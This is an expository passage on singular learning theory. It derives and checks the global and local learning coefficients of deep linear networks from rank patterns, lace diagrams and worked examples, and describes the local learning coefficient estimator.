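½ [δ_(0)² + Σ e_k²] + Σ e_k (δ_(k) − δ_(0)).

The task is to minimize the codimension over non-negative integers e_1, …, e_N with sum δ_(0). Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi treat this as a search for the closest lattice point, but one can also assign the lost dimensions one at a time. Assigning another dimension to layer k raises the codimension by e_k + δ_(k) − δ_(0) + ½, so the smallest increase always comes from the layer where e_k + δ_(k) is currently smallest.

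This works like pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor under layer k has height δ_(k), and the e_k are the depths of the water. The water covers the lowest parts of the floor and settles at the level S/ℓ. Layers whose floor is above this level stay dry, and these are the ones that Aoyagi's rule leaves out. Since the e_k must be whole numbers, the surface cannot always be flat. Among the ℓ selected layers after the first width, a end at height t and the other ℓ − a at height t − 1. Substituting these heights gives a codimension of

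½ [a t² + (ℓ − a)(t − 1)² − Σ δ_(i)²],

and half of this is the second term in Aoyagi's formula.

In the example with widths 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13, seven lost dimensions go to layers with floors at 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13. One solution assigns 4, 2 and 1 of these dimensions to the first three layers, raising them to heights 11, 10 and 10. The extra unit of height could equally be in the second or third layer, so there are three largest components, each of codimension 39. In general, the number of largest components is the binomial coefficient "ℓ choose a".

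Theorem 8.6 of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also restates the multiplicity, but loses the "+1". It gives

m = ℓ² {S/ℓ} (1 − {S/ℓ}),

where the braces denote the fractional part. This equals a(ℓ − a). The loss (w_1w_2)² shows the error. Its three widths are all 1, so S = 3, ℓ = 2 and a = 1, and the printed formula gives m = 1. The area calculation for (xy)² gave m = 2 at the origin, as Aoyagi's formula does. Another result in the same paper, Proposition 8.4, confirms this. If two functions depend on separate variables and have the same coefficient, the multiplicity of their product is the sum of their multiplicities, here 1 + 1. For a one-layer network, the printed formula would even give m = 0, which is impossible for the order of a pole.

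### The order of the widths

For B = 0, Aoyagi's formula depends only on the sorted widths, so reordering the layers does not change λ or m. For example, widths 2, 3, 2 and widths 2, 2, 3 both give λ = 2. With a nonzero target, the order of the hidden layers still does not matter, but the first term of the formula contains the input and output widths separately. If r = 1, λ is 2 for widths 2, 3, 2 and 2.5 for widths 2, 2, 3.

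Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove the invariance of the codimension without using Aoyagi's result. Write P_s for the power series 1/((1 − q)(1 − q²)···(1 − q^s)), with P_0 = 1. For product zero, they use methods from algebraic topology to derive the series

Σ_s (−1)^s q^(s(s−1)/2) P_s P_{d_0−s} P_{d_1−s} ··· P_{d_N−s},

where s runs from 0 to the smallest width. The exponent of its lowest-degree term is the codimension of the zero-loss set, and the coefficient of that term is the number of largest components. The widths enter only through a product, so their order cannot matter. For widths 1, 1 and 1, the series is

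1/(1 − q)³ − 1/(1 − q) = 2q + …,

which correctly gives two components of codimension 1, the two coordinate axes. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect that an elementary algebraic proof of the invariance exists, but they do not have one.

### How depth affects the coefficient

Suppose that all layers have width 10 and that B = 0. Each additional layer adds 100 weights. The formula gives the following values:

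| Layers N | Half the number of weights | λ | Multiplicity | Largest components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 37.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 150 | 33.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 250 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 500 | 27.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 27.5 | 101 | 184,756 |

Only the single-layer network, whose minimum is non-degenerate, has a coefficient λ equal to half its number of weights. With 20 layers, λ is less than 3% of that number.

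Halving the earlier codimension formula for equal widths gives

λ = ½ r(2d − r) + ¼ [(d − r)² + Σ n_k²],

with the losses n_k spread over the layers as evenly as possible. Depth matters only through Σ n_k². One layer must lose all ten dimensions itself, so the sum is 100. Two layers can lose five each, which gives 50, and five layers can lose two each, which gives 20. With ten layers, each loses one, and the sum is 10. More layers cannot reduce it further, because ten whole units of loss always contribute at least 10. The extra layers simply lose nothing.

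In general, λ stops falling once N reaches d − r. From then on,

λ = ½ r(2d − r) + ¼ (d − r)(d − r + 1).

For B = 0 this is d(d + 1)/4, slightly more than half the one-layer value d²/2, so depth never quite halves the coefficient in networks of equal width. Depth has less effect when the target has higher rank. With d = 10 and r = 5, λ falls from 50 for one layer to 45 for five or more, and if B is invertible, it is 50 at every depth. If the number of layers N is fixed and B = 0, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's formula for the codimension gives λ ≈ (N + 1)d²/(4N) for large d. In very wide networks, λ therefore keeps falling up to greater depths, but each additional layer lowers it by less than the one before.

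In the KAKEN report, Aoyagi takes the formula as evidence that deeper models generalise better, and as a way to prove double descent, in which a model's test error rises and then falls again as the model grows. The formula partly supports the first claim. The expected excess error of Bayesian prediction is about λ/n for large n, so the deeper networks in the table have a smaller error when B = 0. But this applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, not to those of a single trained network. The formula alone does not prove double descent, because λ never rises as layers are added at equal width.

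The multiplicity continues to change after λ has settled. For N ≥ d − r it is

m = (d − r)(N − d + r) + 1,

so in the example it grows by 10 with every layer beyond the tenth. It is not a count of the components through the origin: at N = 20, it is 101, while the largest components alone number 184,756. Nor is it always large at the most degenerate points. Hitchcock and Hoogland state that these points have multiplicity greater than one, but m = 1 whenever N divides d − r, as it does for 2, 5 and 10 layers in the table.

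A multiplicity of m = 101 matters at realistic sample sizes. With a million data points, the λ log n term in the free energy is about 380, and the (m − 1) log log n term subtracted from it is about 263. The volume law also has corrections with lower powers of the logarithm, which shrink slowly relative to the leading term. For a deep network like this one, λ log n alone can therefore be a poor approximation to the free energy even with a large dataset.

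## How does the coefficient at a point depend on its partial ranks?

A network with widths 2, 1 and 1 has a row (a, a′) as its first layer and a single number b as its second. For the target B = 0, K = b²(a² + a′²). The zero-loss set, which Shewchuk and Bhattacharya draw as an example, consists of the plane b = 0 and the line a = a′ = 0, which meet at the origin. Away from the origin, K is comparable to b² near points of the plane, so λ = 1/2 there, and to a² + a′² near points of the line, so λ = 1 there. At the origin both factors of K vanish, but they involve separate variables. The coefficient of such a product is the smaller of the factors' two coefficients, by a rule that Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list, so λ = 1/2 at the origin too.

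The plane has codimension 1 and the line has codimension 2. All three values therefore equal half the local codimension:

λ(W) = ½ (number of weights − dimension of the largest component through W).

This is the local formula for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland state it as a theorem for equal widths, while Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi write only that they expect it to hold at every solution.

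The upper bound λ ≤ c/2 came from a tube of nearly optimal weights around the largest component through W. According to the formula, nothing else near W changes the exponent, not even the places where components cross. So λ equals the global coefficient at every point of the largest components and is larger at all other solutions.

### From ranks to components

The rank pattern of W shows which components pass through it. W lies on the component with maximal pattern S exactly when r_ij ≤ s_ij for all i and j. To find λ(W), one lists the maximal patterns that are at least as large as the pattern R of W, calculates the codimension of each component and halves the smallest. For layers of equal width d, Hitchcock and Hoogland write this as

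λ(W) = ½ [r(2d − r) + min c(S)],

where c(S) is the sum over pairs of segments from the codimension formula. The minimum runs over the maximal patterns S ≥ R with s_0N = r.

Their theorem omits the condition s_0N = r, although their algorithm includes it. Without this condition, the only maximal pattern is the one in which every partial product is invertible. This pattern has c = 0, so the formula would give λ = ½r(2d − r) at every solution, and therefore λ = 0 when B = 0. The theorem also gives the inverse of the map from ranks to segment counts instead of the map itself.

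The same procedure works for unequal widths if the components are known. In the earlier example with widths 4, 6 and 5 and 54 weights, the largest component has dimension 35 and the other two have dimension 34. A solution lies on the largest component if W_1 has rank at most 3 and W_2 has rank at most 4. In the 12 of 17 strata that meet this condition, λ = (54 − 35)/2 = 9.5. In the other five, W_1 has rank 4 or W_2 has rank 5, and λ = 10. If W_2 has rank 5, changes to W_1 alone can move the product W_2W_1 in all 20 directions. If W_1 has rank 4, changes to W_2 alone can do the same. In both cases K is comparable to a sum of 20 squares, which confirms that λ = 10.

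The dimension of a point's stratum is a poor predictor of λ here. In Shewchuk and Bhattacharya's table for this network, the 12 strata with λ = 9.5 have dimensions from 11 to 35, and the five with λ = 10 have dimensions from 26 to 34. The value of λ depends only on the component, and a point in a low-dimensional stratum can lie on a high-dimensional component.

The Hessian does not give λ either. At points of the smallest stratum, the table lists 46 independent directions in which the product does not change to first order, so the Hessian has rank 54 − 46 = 8. Half of this rank is 4, far below the true λ of 9.5. The 46 directions do not form a 46-dimensional set of solutions, because no component of the solution set has more than 35 dimensions.

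### Equal widths as a small optimisation problem

When all layers have width d, a component is fixed by the numbers n_k of dimensions that its layers lose, and its typical points have partial ranks

s_ij = d − (n_{i+1} + … + n_j).

The condition r_ij ≤ s_ij then becomes an upper bound on the losses in a block of consecutive layers. Inserting the codimension of the component gives

λ(W) = ½ r(2d − r) + ¼ [(d − r)² + min Σ n_k²],

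where the minimum runs over all non-negative integers n_1, …, n_N with

n_1 + … + n_N = d − r and n_{i+1} + … + n_j ≤ d − r_ij for all i < j.

The first condition holds because the network maps d dimensions to r. For a single layer, the second condition is n_k ≤ d − rank W_k. Layer k loses d − rank W_k dimensions at W and n_k at typical points of the component. Since W is a limit of such points and rank cannot rise in a limit, layer k loses at least as many dimensions at W as at those points.

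The bounds for longer blocks express the same fact about partial products, and they can be stricter than the bounds for the separate layers. If W_1 maps a direction to zero and W_2 would map the same direction to zero, their product loses that direction only once. Because the total loss is fixed, a bound on one block also forces the layers outside it to lose at least r_ij − r dimensions together.

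One choice that always meets the conditions is n_k = r_{0,k−1} − r_0k, the number of dimensions by which layer k reduces the image of the input. Layers i+1 to j then together lose r_0i − r_0j dimensions, which is at most d − r_ij by Sylvester's inequality.

An equivalent form is easier to use by hand. Since the n_k add up to d − r, the square (d − r)² equals Σ n_k² plus twice the sum of the products n_j n_k over all pairs of different layers. Substituting this gives

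λ(W) = ½ [d² − max Σ_{j<k} n_j n_k].

λ equals d²/2, the value for a single layer, minus ½ for every pair of lost dimensions that belong to different layers. The ranks at W limit how evenly the lost dimensions can be spread across layers, and hence how far λ can fall below d²/2.

One can find the optimum without listing the components by starting with every n_k = 0 and assigning the lost dimensions one at a time. Each goes to the layer with the fewest losses so far, skipping any layer where another loss would break a bound. This is the water-filling procedure for the global coefficient, with upper limits added on the losses in some layers or blocks of layers.

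The greedy procedure works because of Frobenius's rank inequality,

r_pj + r_iq ≤ r_ij + r_pq for p ≤ i ≤ j ≤ q.

It makes the bounds submodular, which here means that the sum of the bounds for two overlapping blocks is at least the sum of the bounds for their union and intersection. With submodular bounds, greedy assignment always places all d − r losses, and it minimises any sum of convex functions, such as Σ n_k².

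Hitchcock and Hoogland instead list all maximal patterns above R by solving a sequence of integer programs. They report that this becomes infeasible for larger networks because the number of patterns grows. For example, with five layers of width 50 and a target of rank one, 292,825 components pass through each point of the smallest stratum, while the greedy procedure needs only 49 assignments.

If the widths never decrease from input to output, the lace diagram still has horizontal rows, but the bound for a block becomes d_i − r_ij, and the codimension includes an extra term Σ n_k(d_k − d_0) for losing dimensions in wider layers. The greedy procedure then picks the allowed layer with the smallest n_k + d_k. The case where widths never increase reduces to this one, because transposing the product reverses the order of the layers. Handling widths that both increase and decrease would first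 require the full description of the components, which Koncki and Rimányi leave open.

### Two layers

With two layers of width d, the conditions are n_1 + n_2 = d − r, n_1 ≤ d − rank W_1 and n_2 ≤ d − rank W_2, and

λ(W) = ½ (d² − max n_1 n_2).

The product is largest when the losses are as equal as possible. Let ρ be the larger of the two layer ranks. If ρ is at most (d + r)/2, neither bound prevents the most equal division, and λ has its global value. For larger ρ, the layer with rank ρ can lose only d − ρ dimensions. The other layer has to lose the remaining ρ − r, so

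λ(W) = ½ [d² − (d − ρ)(ρ − r)].

The smaller of the two ranks has no effect on λ.

For two 2×2 layers and B = 0, the layers must together lose two dimensions. On the strata (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), neither layer is invertible, so each can lose one dimension and λ = ½(4 − 1) = 3/2. On (2,0) and (0,2), one layer is invertible and the other must lose both dimensions, so λ = 2. On (2,0), for example, W_1 is invertible, so the four entries of W_2W_1 can replace those of W_2 as coordinates. K is then a sum of four squares, which gives λ = 2.

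The point where all weights are zero therefore has the same λ as a typical point of the largest component, although the first is a stratum of dimension 0 and the second lies in a stratum of dimension 5. The solutions with an invertible layer are the less degenerate ones.

If the target has rank one, two 2×2 layers have only one dimension to lose. A single loss cannot be divided between layers, so n_1n_2 = 0 and λ = 2 at every solution. There are three strata, (1,1), (2,1) and (1,2), and they differ only in multiplicity. The reduction to a narrower network works near any solution, not just in the smallest stratum. Here it makes K comparable to

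three squares + (c_1c_2)²,

where c_1 and c_2 are the weights of a network of width one. On (1,1), both are zero at the solution, so the last term is a crossing of two lines and m = 2. On the other two strata, one of them is nonzero and m = 1.

The same happens in every network whose layers all have width d and whose target has rank d − 1. At all solutions λ = d²/2, and the multiplicity m is the number of singular layers. With 20 layers of width 10 and a target of rank 9, λ is always 50, while m ranges from 1 to 20. Two solutions in different strata can therefore have the same λ but differ in the log log n term of the free energy.

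Two 4×4 layers with B = 0 give three different values. The 32 weights have 15 strata, one for each pair of ranks that add up to at most 4:

| Larger rank ρ | Strata (rank W_1, rank W_2) | Division of the losses | λ | Dimensions of the strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | The nine with both ranks at most 2 | 2 and 2 | 6 | 0 to 20 |
| 3 | (3,0), (0,3), (3,1), (1,3) | 1 and 3 | 13/2 | 15 or 19 |
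| 4 | (4,0), (0,4) | 0 and 4 | 8 | 16 |

Again, λ does not follow the dimension of the stratum. The strata (3,0), (4,0) and (2,1) have dimensions 15, 16 and 17 and coefficients 13/2, 8 and 6, respectively. The stratum (4,0) is itself a component, so its points lie on no larger component. The stratum (3,0) lies in the closure of (3,1), which has dimension 19, and (2,1) lies in the closure of (2,2), of dimension 20.

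Even strata of equal dimension can have different coefficients. With two 3×3 layers and B = 0, the strata (1,1) and (3,0) both have dimension 9. On (1,1), one layer can lose one dimension and the other two, so λ = ½(9 − 2) = 7/2. On (3,0), the second layer must lose all three, so λ = 9/2.

### Three layers

With three layers, the ranks of the individual layers no longer determine λ. Take three 3×3 layers and the target B = 0, and compare two solutions:

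| Solution | W_1 | W_2 | W_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | diag(1,1,0) | diag(1,1,0) | diag(0,0,1) |
| Q | diag(1,1,0) | diag(0,1,1) | diag(1,0,0) |

At both solutions, the layers have ranks 2, 2 and 1, and both W_3W_2 and the whole product are zero. The only difference in their rank patterns is that W_2W_1 has rank 2 at P and rank 1 at Q. The lace diagrams show where this comes from:

```
P, column  0       1       2       3

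           ●───────●───────●       ●
           ●───────●───────●       ●
           ●       ●       ●───────●

Q, column  0       1       2       3

           ●───────●       ●───────●
           ●───────●───────●       ●
           ●       ●───────●       ●
```

At P, the first two layers are cut in the same row. Each has a one-dimensional kernel, but W_1 has already removed the direction that W_2 maps to zero, so the rank of W_2W_1 drops by only one. At Q, the cuts are in different rows, and the rank drops by two.

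Three dimensions must be lost in total. At both solutions, the ranks of the single layers give n_1 ≤ 1, n_2 ≤ 1 and n_3 ≤ 2. The bound n_2 + n_3 ≤ 3 from W_3W_2 already follows from these. The product W_2W_1 gives n_1 + n_2 ≤ 1 at P and n_1 + n_2 ≤ 2 at Q.

At P, the third layer must therefore lose at least two dimensions, and it cannot lose more. The possible divisions (n_1, n_2, n_3) are (1,0,2) and (0,1,2). Both have Σ n_k² = 5, so

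λ(P) = ¼ (9 + 5) = 7/2.

At Q, each layer can lose one dimension. The division (1,1,1) has Σ n_k² = 3, so

λ(Q) = ¼ (9 + 3) = 3.

This is also the global coefficient for these widths.

The value at P can be checked without the local formula. Near P, the top-left 2×2 blocks of W_1 and W_2 stay invertible. Changes of basis in the hidden layers, together with column operations on the input side, turn W_2W_1 into a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and c_1c_2, where c_1 and c_2 are both zero at P. Multiplying by W_3 then gives

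K comparable to ‖first two columns of W_3‖² + (c_1c_2)² ‖third column of W_3‖².

The third column of W_3 is (0,0,1) at P, so its length is close to 1 near P and does not affect the exponent. The other two columns contribute six squares, which add 3 to λ, and (c_1c_2)² adds another ½. So λ = 3 + ½ = 7/2, as the local formula predicts, with multiplicity 2.

The strata of P and Q have dimensions 19 and 18, so their codimensions are 8 and 9. Half the codimension is 4 at P and 4.5 at Q, which overestimates λ at both points and wrongly makes P the more degenerate solution. Every partial rank at Q is at most the corresponding rank at P, so Q lies in the closure of P's stratum, and λ drops from 7/2 on that stratum to 3 at Q. The drop occurs because Q also lies on the component with losses (1,1,1), which has codimension 6 and does not contain P.

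An example like this needs at least three lost dimensions (d − r ≥ 3). If d − r is 0 or 1, λ is d²/2 everywhere. If d − r = 2, the two lost dimensions belong either to different layers, which gives λ = ½(d² − 1), or to the same layer, which gives λ = d²/2. The first case is possible exactly when at least two layers are singular, which the layer ranks alone determine. With three lost dimensions, λ also depends on whether the kernels of different layers remove the same directions, as those of the first two layers do at P.

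### The range of values on one zero-loss set

Before these local calculations, Lau and colleagues wrote that they did not expect the coefficient to differ much between the global minima of a deep linear network, but were not certain. For networks of equal width, the local formula shows how large the differences can be.

The largest value of λ is d²/2. If d − r is at least 2, it occurs exactly at the solutions with a single singular layer. The product is then an invertible linear function of that layer's weights, so the loss near the solution looks like that of a one-layer network with extra directions that don't affect it. A second singular layer always allows one of the rank losses to be moved there, which lowers λ.

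The smallest value is the global coefficient. In networks with at least d − r layers, each loss can have a layer to itself, and the gap between the largest and smallest values is

¼ (d − r)(d − r − 1).

For ten layers of width 10 and B = 0, λ therefore ranges from 27.5 to 50. This difference can greatly affect the posterior because it appears as an exponent of n. Even the gap of ½ between Q and P gives the neighbourhood of Q more posterior weight than that of P by a factor of order √n, up to a power of log n.

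The gap narrows as the target's rank approaches the width. With ten layers of width 10 and a target of rank 8, λ ranges only from 49.5 to 50.

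## Which parts of the local formula are proved?

The formula for the global coefficient is proved for all widths and depths, but the local formula is less firmly established. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi left it to future work in 2024. Building on that article, Hitchcock and Hoogland state their theorem for equal widths in the 2026 revision of their paper, and they take the true values for their generic test points from this theorem.

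No proof follows their statement. The remark after it cites Theorem 8.6 of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi for the observation that learning coefficients equal half the local codimension, but that theorem concerns only the global coefficient. Non-exhaustive searches by topic, author and the title of a sequel that Pepin Lehalleur had announced found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Much of the formula nevertheless follows from results that are already established, and some of the remaining cases yield to short calculations.

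### Bounds from both sides

Let C be the codimension of the zero-loss set, which is that of its largest components. Every solution W satisfies

½ C ≤ λ(W) ≤ ½ (local codimension at W).

The global coefficient is a lower bound on the local coefficient, and the upper bound comes from the tube of nearly optimal weights around the largest component through W. If W lies on a component of the largest dimension, the local codimension at W is C and the two bounds agree. The formula holds on all of these components, including points where they cross each other or meet smaller ones. The argument works for any widths, but it depends on Aoyagi's resolution of singularities for the global value.

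This covers the smallest stratum, including Hitchcock and Hoogland's special test points. It also covers an entire network if all its components have the same dimension, as with widths 2, 3, 2 and target B = 0, or layers of equal width d and a target of rank d − 1. In other networks, the ranks determine whether a solution is covered. In Koncki and Rimányi's example with widths 2, 3, 2, 3, this gives λ = 2 wherever W_3 and W_2W_1 both have rank at most one.

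The lower and upper bounds differ away from the largest components. At the solution P from the three-layer example, they give only 3 ≤ λ ≤ 7/2.

### Typical points of the smaller components

A smooth zero-loss set does not guarantee that λ equals half the codimension. Kurumadani gives the example of a mixture of two binomial distributions with three parameters. Near one solution, the zero-loss set is a line, so half the codimension is 1. But in suitable coordinates the loss behaves like θ_1² + 8θ_2⁴. Because the loss is quartic rather than quadratic in θ_2, λ is only ½ + ¼ = ¾.

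The rank of the Hessian counts the directions in which the loss grows quadratically, and λ is at least half this rank. The LessWrong post *the hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* calls this lower bound a known result. If the rank equals the local codimension, the lower and upper bounds on λ coincide.

In a deep linear network, they coincide at every point of a stratum with a maximal rank pattern, which means at typical points of every component, large or small. This is because every move in the lace diagram of a maximal pattern must create a segment from the input to the output, because any other move would lead to a larger pattern with the same r. So in each pair that the codimension formula counts, one segment starts in column 0 and the other ends in column N.

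A small weight that joins these two segments changes one entry of the product to first order, and different pairs of segments change different entries. Small weights can also change the r(d_0 + d_N − r) entries whose row or column belongs to a full-length segment. The number of independent first-order changes is therefore at least the codimension of the component, and it cannot be larger. This number is also the rank of the Hessian, so the loss is quadratic in every direction transverse to the component, and λ is half the component's codimension.

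For three 3×3 layers and B = 0, this settles the formula at typical points of the component with losses (1,0,2), which has codimension 7. P also lies on this component, but its stratum is not maximal. The Hessian at P has rank 6, which again gives a lower bound of 3.

### Two layers

Two-layer networks need no such restriction. Let W_1 have rank a, W_2 rank b and the product rank r. Then

λ(W) = ½ (a d_2 + b d_0 − ab) + λ_0(d_0 − a, d_1 − a − b + r, d_2 − b),

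where λ_0 is the coefficient at the origin of a two-layer network with the given widths and target zero. If one of these widths is zero, so is λ_0.

The derivation repeatedly splits off squares of free coordinates, and each square adds ½ to λ. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) uses the same principle to study low-rank updates to pretrained networks.

Suppose first that B = 0. Near the solution, a change of basis in the hidden layer and column operations on the input side turn W_1 into a block-diagonal matrix with an identity block of size a and a small block C. In the new basis, let V be the first a columns of W_2 and U the others. The product is then (V, UC), so

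K is comparable to ‖V‖² + ‖UC‖².

The entries of V are free and vanish at the solution, which gives a d_2 squares. Since W_2 maps the image of W_1 to zero, its rank b comes entirely from U. The same operations turn U into an identity block of size b and a small block D. They also divide C into its first b rows, C_1, and the remaining rows, C_2. Up to constant factors,

‖UC‖² = ‖C_1‖² + ‖DC_2‖².

C_1 gives another b(d_0 − a) squares. The last term is the loss of a two-layer network with widths d_0 − a, d_1 − a − b and d_2 − b, at the point where all its weights are zero. For a target of rank r, the problem first reduces to one for a narrower network with target zero. This reduction contributes r(d_0 + d_2 − r) squares, and adding them and collecting terms gives the general formula.

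The same coordinates describe the zero-loss set. Its local codimension at W is the number of squares plus the codimension of the set where DC_2 = 0. Every component of that set passes through the origin, so by the global theorem λ_0 is half the set's codimension. Therefore λ(W) is half the local codimension of the zero-loss set at every solution of every two-layer network.

The network with widths 4, 6 and 5 and a target of rank one has solutions where both layers have rank 2. At these solutions, the squares contribute ½(10 + 8 − 4) = 7 and the remaining network contributes λ_0(2, 3, 3) = 5/2, which gives the expected 9.5. When the layers have ranks 3 and 4, no network remains and the squares contribute all 9.5.

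The reduction also gives the multiplicity m, because the squares do not affect it. For two 9×9 layers with B = 0, λ is 30.5 whether the layers have ranks 4 and 4 or ranks 4 and 5, but m differs. With ranks 4 and 4, the remaining network has widths 5, 1 and 5, and m = 2. With ranks 4 and 5, its hidden layer has width zero, so m = 1.

Some deeper networks reduce to this case. If the layers have equal width and W_k is invertible, the product of W_k with a neighbouring layer can replace that neighbour as a coordinate. The loss then no longer depends on W_k separately, so the layer can be dropped. The formula therefore holds at every solution with at most two singular layers, at any depth.

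### Chains of segments

The remaining cases are solutions of networks with three or more layers that lie only on smaller components and where the loss is not quadratic in all directions across the zero-loss set. Several of these smaller components typically meet at such solutions, as they do at P.

Suppose again that B = 0 and that W has the form of a lace diagram. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi recall Voigt's lemma that the directions leading out of a stratum correspond to the pairs of segments in the codimension formula. For each pair, one can add a small joining weight from the last dot of one segment to the dot of the other segment in the next column. These weights, together with changes of basis, describe all points near W. Changes of basis alter K by at most a constant factor, so only the joining weights affect λ.

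An input vector now passes to the end of its segment, crosses a joining weight to another segment, and continues until it reaches the output. Each entry of the product is therefore a sum over chains of segments from one input dot to one output dot, and each chain contributes the product of its joining weights. If a single joining weight connects the two dots, that weight appears in no other entry, so the entry can serve as a free coordinate, which adds ½ to λ.

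In a two-layer network, the only chains with more than one joining weight run from an isolated dot in column 0 through one in column 1 to one in column 2. Together they form the matrix product DC_2. With three layers, a chain from an isolated input dot to an isolated output dot can pass either through a segment from column 1 to column 2, which takes two joining weights, or through isolated dots in both columns, which takes three. If both routes exist, the same entry adds products of two weights to products of three. The remaining equations then no longer describe a smaller network of the same kind, because all terms in an ordinary matrix product have the same number of factors.

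This complication does not arise at P. A single joining weight leads from each of the two segments that end in column 2 to each of the three output dots. The isolated input dot reaches only one output dot, through a chain of two joining weights x and y. So K is comparable to six squares plus (xy)², the same form that gave λ(P) = 7/2 earlier.

For layers of equal width, a similar calculation settles every solution with d − r ≤ 3. If d − r is at most 2, W either lies on a largest component or has only one singular layer. If d − r = 3, the reduction to target zero leaves 3×3 layers, and the invertible ones can be dropped. The case where two or fewer singular layers remain is already covered. With three or more, W lies on a largest component if three layers can lose one dimension each. The rank bounds prevent this only if the product of all layers but the first, or of all layers but the last,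 has rank 2.

Suppose that the last layer is the exception. K is then comparable to

six squares + (c_1c_2···c_p)² ‖z‖²,

where p is the number of other layers, each c_k is a coordinate that vanishes at W, and z is one column of the last layer. The variables in the last term are separate. Each c_k alone would give ½, and z gives 3/2 if it vanishes at W and has no effect otherwise. So λ = 7/2, which is again half the local codimension. Transposing the product handles the case where the first layer is the exception.

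The solution Q, which has the same layer ranks as P, shows how the equations can differ from those of a network even without competing routes. Two joining weights x_1 and x_2 lead into the segment from column 1 to column 2, and three weights y_1, y_2 and y_3 lead out of it. A two-layer network of widths 2, 1 and 3 would have all six products x_iy_j as entries. At Q, the product x_2y_1 occurs in an entry that also has a single joining weight, so it disappears into a free coordinate. K is comparable to

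four squares + (x_1y_1)² + (x_1² + x_2²)(y_2² + y_3²).

All the remaining equations are monomials, and *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) quotes a rule from Shaowei Lin for computing the threshold from the exponents in this case. In an equivalent form of the rule, each variable gets a non-negative number, and the numbers in every monomial must add up to at least 1. The coefficient for these equations is half the smallest possible total. Here, the smallest total is 2, reached by assigning 1 to x_1 and x_2 and 0 to the others. Half of that is 1, so λ(Q) = 2 + 1 = 3, which agrees with the value from the bounds.

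### When two routes compete

Monomial rules do not apply directly if two routes lead to the same entry, because their contributions can cancel. A small example has widths 4, 2, 2 and 4 and target B = 0, with W_1 = 0, W_3 = 0 and W_2 = diag(1, 0). Near this solution, changes of basis turn W_2 into diag(1, c) with c close to zero. Let p and u be the columns of W_3, and let qᵀ and vᵀ be the rows of W_1. Then

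K is comparable to ‖p qᵀ + c u vᵀ‖²,

where p, q, u and v are vectors in four dimensions.

The largest component of the whole zero-loss set is W_2 = 0, which has codimension 4, but W does not lie on it. The largest components through W are those where c = 0 and either p = 0 or q = 0, and they have codimension 5. The general bounds therefore give 2 ≤ λ ≤ 5/2. The Hessian vanishes at W, so it does not tighten these bounds.

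A direct estimate of the volume closes the gap. Suppose the matrix p qᵀ + c u vᵀ has norm at most δ, so that K is at most about δ². Applying this matrix to the unit vector q/‖q‖ shows that p lies within δ/‖q‖ of a point determined by the other variables. When those variables are fixed, p therefore ranges over a volume of at most a constant times min(1, (δ/‖q‖)⁴). Integrating this bound over q gives at most a constant times δ⁴ log(1/δ).

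Applied to vectors perpendicular to q, the same condition requires

|c| ‖u‖ ‖v_⊥‖ ≤ δ,

where v_⊥ is the part of v perpendicular to q. The volume of the triples (c, u, v) that satisfy this is at most a constant times δ, whatever q is. The total volume is therefore at most a constant times δ⁵ log(1/δ). In terms of ε = δ², the exponent is at least 5/2, so λ = 5/2 and the formula holds here as well.

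The method extends to some networks of equal width. One example has three 6×6 layers with B = 0, W_1 = W_3 = 0 and W_2 of rank 5. The vectors p and q become matrices, p with five columns and q with five rows. The estimate gives λ ≥ ½(24 + 1) = 12.5, where 24 is the codimension of the zero-product set for widths 6, 5 and 6. The largest components through this solution have losses such as (3,1,2) and codimension 25, so the upper bound is also 12.5. The network's global coefficient is 12.

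But separating the two routes this way does not always give a sharp bound. With three 9×9 layers, B = 0, W_1 = W_3 = 0 and W_2 of rank 7, the same estimate gives ½(51 + 3) = 27, which is no better than the global coefficient. The local codimension is 55, because the middle layer can lose at most two dimensions and the most even division is then (4,2,3) or (3,2,4). The formula therefore predicts λ = 27.5, but these bounds give only 27 ≤ λ ≤ 27.5. Hitchcock and Hoogland's theorem covers this solution.

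A proof for all rank patterns would have to control the cancellations between routes. One possible tool is a theorem that Jaudon published in November 2026, which expresses the real threshold of a polynomial in terms of curves. For each order n, the curves along which the polynomial vanishes to exactly that order form a set called a contact locus. The threshold is the smallest ratio, over all n, of the codimension of this set to n. For a deep linear network, the curves are tuples of matrices whose entries are polynomials in one variable. A version of the theorem for curves that start near W would turn the local formula into a lower bound on the number of conditions that make the product of these matrices vanish to a given order. The paper that Pepin Lehalleur announced in 2024 has "real contact loci" in its title.

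## How is a test of an estimator built from these networks?

To test an estimator, researchers choose a solution whose local learning coefficient λ is known from theory, estimate λ there by sampling, and compare the two values. The sampler draws weights near the solution, and the estimate depends on how far their loss is above the minimum.

### The estimator

Write all the weights as one long vector w, and let w_0 be the solution. L_n is the average loss on n data points. The sampler should draw weights with probability density proportional to

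exp(−nβ L_n(w) − ½γ‖w − w_0‖²).

The number β is an inverse temperature, and a smaller β lets the sampler reach weights with higher loss. The second term is a Gaussian pull of strength γ towards w_0. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w_0)), with β = 1/log n,

where E is the average over the sampled weights. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, the first version of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced this estimator. They adapted a 2013 result of Watanabe for the global coefficient.

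The volume law explains why the formula works. We can see this by ignoring the pull and replacing the loss on the data with K. If m = 1, the weights with K between ε and ε + dε have a volume proportional to ε^(λ−1) dε. The rescaled loss t = nβK of a sampled weight vector therefore has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) e^(−t), whose mean is Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ) = λ.

A multiplicity m above 1 lowers the mean by about (m − 1)/log(nβ). With a million data points, log(nβ) is about 11.2. In the network with 20 layers of width 10 and target B = 0, where λ = 27.5 and m = 101, the correction would be about 9. In networks hundreds of neurons wide, λ is in the tens of thousands and the correction hardly matters.

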